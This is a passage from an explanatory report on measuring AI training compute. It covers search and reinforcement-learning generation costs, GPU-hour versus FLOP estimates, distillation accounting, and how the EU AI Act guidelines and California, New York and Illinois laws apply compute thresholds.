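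Before each move, AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested promising moves, and the program explored the positions they might lead to, running the network again on each new position. This search usually found better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to bring its first guess closer to the search result, which made later searches stronger.

Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and that training on the resulting position took about 10^11. The search used about 540 times as much computation as the training, so a count of training passes alone would miss 99.8% of the work. Training on one example takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so the ratio implies that the program ran the network roughly 1,600 times to choose one move. These figures assume that the network trained on each position once.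 If it had trained on each position ten times, the search would still have made up 98% of the total.

Erben and colleagues would count all of this search as training compute. Their test is whether a computation updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state, as AlphaGo Zero's games did.

### How reasoning models learn from their own answers

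Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it text to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied this method to the base version of DeepSeek-V3 to make a model called R1-Zero. The process repeats these steps:

1. The software selects a batch of questions with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems.
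2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, one token at a time.
3. A program scores each answer, for example by comparing the result with the known solution or by running the code.
4. The software subtracts the average score for that question from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation.
5. A training step makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

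Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every answer gets zero and the comparison provides no training signal. Some developers discard such groups before the training step, but after the chips have generated them.

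### A worked budget

Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, compared with the usual six for training on it. The total for reinforcement learning is therefore

C = 2 × N × T_generated + 6 × N × T_trained

where N is the number of active parameters and the two T terms are the numbers of tokens generated and used for training.

A hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters writes 10,000 answers in each of 10,000 rounds. At an average of 10,000 tokens per answer, it generates one trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The rest of the compute budget depends on how many answers the developer keeps.

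| Share of tokens used for training | Generation (FLOP) | Training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 25% |
| 50% | 8.0 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 40% |
| 25% | 8.0 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 57% |
| 4% | 8.0 × 10^22 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 89% |

If the developer keeps a quarter of the generated tokens for training, counting only the training steps gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the total for reinforcement learning. Pre-training the model (teaching it to predict ordinary text) on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning would add about 4% to that.

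The last row is close to a real case in *Divergent Paths* (2026), which uses the same formula for an agent with 8.19 billion parameters and attributes 89% of the operations to generation. That implies the agent processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token used in training. The generation count includes text the agent read as well as text it wrote, and the developers discarded groups in which every attempt received the same reward.

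It is unclear whether discarded answers count under the test that Erben and colleagues propose, because these answers depend on the model's current state but never change its parameters. Leaving them out of the 25% row would reduce the total from 1.4 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^22. Including them makes more sense, because the developer has to generate the answers to find out which questions produce useful differences.

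The formula also omits attention and any computation used to score the answers. A second model of the same size that read every answer would add another 8 × 10^22 FLOP. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) treats scoring as a separate part of the budget and recommends that papers report total FLOP and how it is divided among generation, learning and feedback.

### What GPU-hours capture

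Unlike a count of trained tokens, GPU-hours include the work of generating every answer, even those the developer discards, if the reported hours cover the chips that generate them. But GPU-hours also include time when the chips do very little.

During training, a chip can process all the tokens of an answer together because the text already exists. During generation, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and it must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic. Generating many answers at once lets the chip do more arithmetic per read, but this benefit shrinks as the shorter answers finish. *History Rhymes* (2025) describes a system in which training could not begin until the longest answer was complete. The first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

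Generation took 91% of the total time for a mathematics model in that study and 84% for a coding model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) reports only 49% and 58% in two tests with a 32-billion-parameter model. Those tests used text lengths recorded from a commercial AI service, with longer answers in the second, which may explain some of the difference.

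If both systems trained on every answer, generation accounted for a quarter of the operations. The chips described in *History Rhymes* would then have performed operations at least 16 to 30 times faster in training than in generation, compared with about three to four times faster in Gholipour's tests. Converting GPU-hours into operations would therefore require separate utilisation figures for training and generation.

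Running generation and training on separate GPUs avoids some of the waiting, but the training GPUs for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open language models, still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The 32-billion-parameter model used about five times as much computing capacity for generation as for training, and the seven-billion-parameter model used 14 times as much.

Agents that use outside tools add another delay. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, notes that GPU-hours depend on how quickly search results arrive, so it also compares the number of model updates and attempts. An earlier system used about 13 times as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as the paper's method, but only 6.8 times as many attempts.

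### Scaling laws measured in GPU-hours

The largest public study of how reinforcement learning improves with compute also measures compute in GPU-hours. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA GB200s, mostly to train an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a method called ScaleRL. They then removed those choices one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, before running the full method for 100,000 GPU-hours.

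They measured the share of answers that were correct on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the score after C GPU-hours, and R_0 is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run had a ceiling of about 0.645 and closely predicted the scores over the other 50,000. A power law, the form that Kaplan and colleagues used for pre-training, wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

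Different methods had different ceilings. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Many other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but led to better final scores, so a short test could favour the method with the lower final score.

These results help a developer with similar chips decide how to spend a budget, but they are harder to compare with other work. ScaleRL's longest run and DeepSeek's R1-Zero both took about 100,000 GPU-hours. However, ScaleRL used GB200s, whose peak 16-bit speed is about 2.5 times that of DeepSeek's H800s, and its model used eight billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for R1-Zero. The similar GPU-hours therefore don't show that the two runs performed the same number of operations or generated the same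 number of answers.

A reduction in GPU-hours can also come from better scheduling rather than better learning. Khatri and colleagues found that one way of coordinating generation and training reached the performance ceiling sooner, which they attribute to less idle time. Its advantage might be smaller if compute were measured in operations.

Their usual setup had 64 GPUs generating answers and 16 training on them. If the model trained on every answer, the training GPUs performed three-quarters of the operations, or 12 times as many per chip as the generating GPUs. If it discarded half the answers, the training GPUs performed six times as many per chip. Assuming that all 80 GPUs ran at a utilisation typical of pre-training would greatly overestimate the total operations.

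### DeepSeek-R1 and the 20% estimate

In a widely cited estimate from January 2025, Epoch AI calculated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had not disclosed how many answers it used in each update, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project, and called this the largest source of uncertainty. With 8,000 updates and 4,000 tokens per answer, the total is about two trillion tokens.

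DeepSeek's later figures imply a much lower total. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 512 answers per update over 10,400 updates, or 5.3 million answers. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 21 billion tokens, about a hundredth of Epoch AI's number. The answers became longer late in training, so the true average may be higher. But even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would have been only about 210 billion.

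At 4,000 tokens per answer and eight operations per active parameter for each token, the R1-Zero run took 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training. DeepSeek reports 101,000 H800-hours for the run, which is 3.8% of the pre-training hours. The two figures imply a utilisation of less than 2% of the 16-bit peak. Actual utilisation may have been higher if answers were longer or if DeepSeek generated answers that it never used. But even at the 35% utilisation of V3's pre-training, those hours would yield only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate.

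Erben and colleagues repeat the 20% figure as evidence that developers were shifting compute away from pre-training. DeepSeek's records do not support a shift that large. Producing R1, including R1-Zero and the creation of training data, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of the GPU-hours used to pre-train V3. Khatri and colleagues describe R1-Zero as using 3.75% of pre-training compute, but this is also a ratio of GPU-hours.

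### Shares reported in 2026

Some newer models have used far more reinforcement learning. The AI company Reflection pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of the same GPUs for four weeks, which took 2.2 times as many GPU-days as pre-training.

The 2.2-fold ratio in GPU-days doesn't imply the same ratio in operations. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning produced just over 100 million attempts. If the model trained on all of them and they averaged 20,000 tokens, this stage took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11% of pre-training, not counting attention. The attempts would have to average about 180,000 tokens for the two stages to match. That is possible because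 Beam can handle passages of a million tokens, but GPU-days alone aren't enough to confirm it.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute for its coding model went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had trained. If the other 15% is Moonshot's training compute, Cursor used more than five times as much as Moonshot. The figure doesn't separate reinforcement learning from other additional training, and Cursor doesn't say whether it measured compute in operations, GPU-hours or cost.

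Reinforcement learning does not always take a large share of training computation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,200 H200-hours of further training and related work, of which reinforcement learning took 763 hours, or 1.4%. The list leaves out discarded runs and the computation used to translate data.

Converting such GPU-hours into FLOP also requires a lower utilisation figure for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but there is little agreement on how low. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) gives 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix. For the same GPU-hours, 20% utilisation implies 20 times as many operations as 1%.

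The shift also makes total compute a less reliable indicator of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

### Who gets the bill for a teacher's work

Developers also train models on text that other models generated. DeepSeek, for example, used 800,000 samples, most produced with a version of R1, to improve six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The training compute counted for a model trained this way could include the compute used to train the model that generated the samples, only the compute used to generate them, or neither.

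The table applies these choices to the student built on Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes 8,000 tokens per sample, as Epoch AI did, and two passes through the data. It counts only V3's pre-training as the teacher's training.

| What the total includes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Student's original training and fine-tuning | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus generating the samples | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 4.0 × 10^24 |

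Generating the samples takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, too little to change the rounded total. Including the teacher's training makes the total more than five times as large.

The argument for including the teacher's training compute is that the student gains abilities that took a lot of compute to develop. But a single teacher can have thousands of students, and its full training compute would then be counted for each one. The calculation can also become circular. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using R1-series models to improve the finished V3. The report lists 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, far fewer than the 147,000 DeepSeek later reported for R1.

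The compute spent generating training data is also harder to count when the teacher model belongs to another company, because the student's developer may not know the teacher's size or training compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax could count the tokens it received, but it would need Claude's active parameter count to calculate the operations used to generate them.

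Erben and colleagues exclude the compute spent generating synthetic data that developers can reuse for other models, although they acknowledge that recital 111 of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They include a teacher model's forward passes when it supplies "soft labels", which are its probabilities for each possible next token. This distinction is hard to defend, because a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student, so a developer could store and reuse them too. Counting the teacher's passes raised the total for Llama 4 Maverick almost sevenfold.

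Excluding all reusable data would also create a loophole. A developer could have one AlphaGo Zero network play millions of games, save them, and train a second network on them. The second network's reported total would omit more than 99% of the computation used to produce it. Erben and colleagues argue that such game positions are much less useful for training a different model, but DeepSeek's smaller models improved greatly from R1's samples. A safer rule would count the computation used to generate data for a particular model or family, and require developers to name any outside teacher model separately.

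### Computation during use

Every training total excludes the computation a finished model performs for its users, just as it excludes an image generator's sampling steps. The hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters would use 8 × 10^22 FLOP a day if it produced one trillion tokens daily, and would match its pre-training compute after 45 days.

Extra computation during use can also improve a model's answers. Training raised R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Generating several answers to each problem and choosing the most common one raised it to 86.7% without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the main compute thresholds impose no obligations based on this kind of computation.

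The boundary between training and use is less clear when a model learns from its users. Cursor releases updated versions of Composer several times a day, using reinforcement learning with rewards based on real interactions. The same forward passes serve customers and produce training data, so a developer could reasonably count them as either training compute or inference compute.

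## The EU guidelines: counting towards 10^23 and 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act makes some legal duties depend on training compute, so developers need to know which operations to count and how precisely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover both in an annex. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

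### What each threshold triggers

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps identify a "general-purpose AI model". The Act defines such a model by its generality and its ability to do many different tasks well, criteria that a small company would find hard to check. The Commission therefore normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

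The Commission allows exceptions to the threshold in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it has unusually broad abilities. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, reports that the consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its original example models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

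The upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

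A developer can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark scores, but it has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't exempt a model because of planned safeguards, which it regards as ways to manage a risk that still exists. It can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

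Developers allocate chips before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer notify the Commission once it has committed its resources, usually no more than two weeks before training starts. At that point the developer can only forecast its chip utilisation.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

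### Two definitions of training compute

The European Commission defines training compute differently for each threshold, so one model can have two correct totals. For the threshold of 10^23 operations, the Commission counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For 10^25, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

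The difference matters most when a model learns from generated data. In one reinforcement-learning example from the previous section, the training steps took 6 × 10^22 FLOP and generating the answers took 8 × 10^22. The cumulative total includes both. The annex doesn't specify whether generating an answer contributes "directly" to an update, so it's unclear whether the 8 × 10^22 FLOP counts towards 10^23.

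The cumulative total must include the forward passes that generated any private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. Discarded reinforcement-learning answers therefore count too, at least towards the upper threshold.

Developers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which they may be unable to distinguish from other public data. This exemption is reasonable for text collected from the web, but as written it also seems to cover data that a developer generates and publishes itself. A developer could then lower its reported total by publishing the data, without changing what the model learned. For a system like AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute to play games than to learn from them,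 publishing the games could remove nearly the whole total.

The Commission also excludes the following:

- training a teacher model used for distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- failed experiments and exploratory research that only taught the developer's staff something
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

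The exclusion for teachers covers their training but doesn't mention their forward passes. Counting those passes could lift Llama 4 Maverick above 10^25 FLOP, as calculated earlier. The general rule favours counting them, since the teacher's predictions improved the student. Similarly, the annex excludes the compute used to train reward models but doesn't mention the compute used to run them.

### The permitted methods and the 30% margin

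Developers can estimate training compute from their hardware or from the model's architecture, using the two formulas from the first section. They must count every operation equally, whatever its number format, so DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit operations count as much as 16-bit ones. The Commission offers 6 × parameters × tokens only for some large, dense language models. For other designs, developers must count the operations in a forward and backward pass and multiply by the number of passes.

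The annex doesn't specify which kind of utilisation to use in the hardware-based formula. Since it excludes recalculated results, model utilisation is the better choice.

An estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and still meet the standard. If the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

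Developers with good records should be able to meet this standard. For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware-based estimate is 19% higher than the formula's at the reported utilisation of 41%. Outsiders will often fail to meet it, because assuming a utilisation of 20–60% leaves an error of up to 50% around the midpoint. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is also wider than the margin.

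### The eight example models

To justify the lower threshold, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens or GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 A100-hours | 10^23 |
| C (language) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
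| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 370,000 H100-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Models A and C show why a parameter count can't replace an estimate of operations:

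Model A: 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model C: 6 × 0.6 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 = 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C, but Model C trained on almost 11 times as many tokens. Model C therefore took 1.7 times as much compute and is the only one of the two above 10^23 operations.

Model G's developer trained it on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times over, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. An estimate based on dataset size would have been 164 times too low.

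The Commission used the hardware-based method for Models B and H and assumed 50% utilisation for both, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. The unrounded estimate for Model B is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold, so assuming a utilisation below about 46% would have put the model under it.

### Model H and Llama 3.2 1B

Model H appears to be Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that Meta released in September 2024. Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists the same 370,000 hours on the same type of H100. It also lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to nine trillion training tokens, the figures needed for the architecture-based formula, which the Commission did not apply to this model.

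Hardware: 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Architecture: 6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The Commission gives the hardware-based estimate as 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This is about ten times the architecture-based estimate, which is below 10^23. If the architecture-based estimate is right, the chips achieved only 5% of their peak speed.

The simplest explanation is that utilisation was far below 50%. This is plausible because implied utilisation falls steadily with model size across Meta's other models.

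| Model | H100-hours | FLOP, by the formula | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 460,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 5% |

The last two rows also suggest that much of the GPU time did not depend much on model size. The 3B model needed 2.6 times as many operations as the 1B model but took only 24% more GPU-hours. If the extra hours all went to the extra operations, the chips performed those at 33% of their peak, an ordinary rate, and about 314,000 hours of each run were fixed overhead. Two models are too few to establish this, but fixed overhead would explain why 50% utilisation fits the smallest model so badly.

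Distillation could account for some of it. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) reports training both small models on predictions from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running the 8B teacher once over nine trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as training the 1B student. Running the 70B teacher over the same data would take another 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The model card lists 86,000 H100-hours for generating these predictions, separately from the training hours. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, about a quarter of what the 70B teacher would need to process all the data. Meta may have used that teacher for only part of the data, or the training hours may include some of the teachers' work. The second possibility would explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

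Pruning is a less likely explanation for the hours, because removing parameters takes little arithmetic compared with training on trillions of tokens. Meta made the small models by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B in a single step and then used distillation to recover the lost performance.

But pruning does affect what Meta would have to count, because the Commission includes the compute used to train any existing parameters a developer builds on in the cumulative total. Adding the 8B model's 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP would raise the 1B model's total to 7.9 × 10^23. However, the 8B model was also a teacher, and the Commission excludes the compute used to train teachers. The Commission doesn't explain in the annex which rule takes priority when one model has both roles.

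For the 10^23 threshold, the formula's 6.6 × 10^22 is probably closer to the Commission's definition than the paper's own estimate, because the formula counts the operations that update the model's parameters. It may still be too low, because it omits attention and the teachers' passes. Attention would have to add about 50% to bring the total to 10^23. The teachers' passes would take the total over the threshold if they count as contributing directly to the updates.

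The outcome may matter little for the 1B model, because the Commission could regard it as a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which took well over 10^23 operations to train. The Commission treats whatever a developer makes from a large pre-training run as part of the same model's life cycle, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make the boundaries between models unclear.

Correcting Model H would not undermine the choice of threshold either. Model H would move from the highest total of the eight to the lowest, but the median would fall only from about 1.55 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23. The error matters more for developers who use the example as guidance, because assuming 50% utilisation for a small model could make their estimate wrong by a factor of ten, far outside the 30% margin.

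### When a transformer is "large"

The European Commission limits the formula 6 × parameters × tokens to large transformers because it leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens. A footnote in the annex defines a model as large if it has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. Almost any language model meets this definition. For an input of 131,072 tokens, one-twelfth is 10,923, and the smallest model in the annex has 600 million parameters.

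The footnote seems to misstate a condition from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws, which the annex cites for the formula. Their condition compares the length of the passage with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. It follows from three steps:

1. A standard transformer with L layers and a width of W has about 12 × L × W² parameters, so a forward pass takes about 24 × L × W² operations per token.
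2. In a passage of T tokens, comparing each token with the earlier ones takes about 2 × L × T × W operations per token.
3. Dividing the second amount by the first gives T / 12W.

Attention is therefore a small addition only if W is much greater than T/12. (The textbook's ratio of T/8D, from the first section, is higher because it counts every pair of tokens and assumes larger layers.)

For Llama 3.1 405B, whose width is 16,384, the corrected ratio gives the same percentages as the earlier detailed count, including 67% for passages of 131,072 tokens. Ouro, with a width of 2,048, reaches 67% at about 16,000 tokens.

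By this ratio, attention adds more than 30% once passages are longer than 3.6 times the model's width. That is about 59,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B but only 7,400 for Ouro. A developer that relied on the footnote while training a narrow model on long texts could report a total well outside the permitted margin. The accuracy requirement would still apply, so the mistake in the footnote would mislead developers more than it would help them avoid the rules.

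### Other ways to count

In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues propose different rules for the cumulative total, although they belonged to a group of experts that advised on the guidelines.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Not counted |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Not counted |
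| Running a teacher to produce soft labels | Not specified | Counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training several models that become one mixture-of-experts model | Sum of all | Largest only |
| Method | Either estimate, within 30% | Both estimates, averaged |

The choice of rule for counting combined models can change the total by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and uses them as the experts in one larger model. Under the guidelines, the total is 9 × 10^25, nine times the upper threshold. Under the rule that Erben and colleagues prefer, the total is 9 × 10^24 plus any later training, which could leave the model below the threshold.

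They argue that combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have. They concede that developers could use their rule to hide computation, but see no evidence that this would become common. The Commission's rule is safer for a cumulative count, because all ten training runs shaped parameters in the final model. The Commission's rule could overstate the combined model's capability, but the developer can raise that when it contests the classification.

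The Commission's treatment of private synthetic data is also stronger, because it avoids the loophole for saved and reused data described in the previous section. But it requires developers to keep records of everything they generate, including material they throw away.

Erben and colleagues based their measurement advice on 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They describe it as a consensus among several leading developers and agree with most of its technical rules, but say it needs additions to cover the Act's idea of "cumulative" compute.

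### Whether to raise 10^25 to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the upper threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think regulators should use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 already covers too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. This range is too wide for planning, but even the lowest figure is more than they want regulators to examine.

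The Commission's capacity gives this argument some weight. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

A single tenfold increase would not solve the problem for long. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the training compute of frontier models grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months. They therefore also propose regular updates. They suggest reviews twice a year in the summary, but in a later chapter they prefer continuous assessment by a dedicated body. Another option is to set the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run, but developers could then influence it by choosing when to disclose their totals.

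Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute each year. The threshold should fall over time if the law is meant to cover every model that reaches a particular level of capability, but rise as training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models. The Act's definition supports the second reading, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission says this standard isn't a fixed level of capability.

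A higher threshold would make the Commission rely more on its power to designate individual models. The current threshold automatically covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, which did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. A threshold of 10^26 operations would automatically cover neither model.

The Commission can change the number without a new law. Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds through delegated acts, which it can adopt itself, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in the MLex article *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on the review that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio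 also supported a revision.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note in February 2026 listed the threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could have reduced the Act's dependence on compute.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 operations within months. The Commission appears to have made no public decision since then, so developers still have to count towards 10^25.

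## State laws in the United States: a 10^26 line and few published figures

The compute thresholds in force in the United States come from state laws and are ten times the EU's upper threshold. California, New York and Illinois place special duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. None of the three laws explains how to count the operations or requires developers to publish the total.

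### From a federal order to three state laws

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed in October of that year. The order required companies to tell the federal government about their plans for training powerful models, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models this covered. Until then, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

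The order defined both integer and floating-point operations. Because it counted integer operations, a design like BitNet could not stay under the threshold by avoiding floating-point arithmetic. The order also counted any "assignment", which stores a value without calculating anything. Under a literal reading, a chip that multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a sum and stores the result performs three operations, while Epoch AI would count two.

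President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total must include the original training run, any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A foundation model must also be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a Go program like AlphaGo Zero would fall outside the law however much compute it used.

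A separate revenue test decides which developers have the heaviest duties. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to answer the bill's opponents, according to an official analysis for the California Assembly.

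New York and Illinois copied the definition of a frontier model almost word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The original act also covered smaller models distilled from larger ones, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

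Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. It goes further than the other two state laws by requiring an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

### What the laws leave undefined

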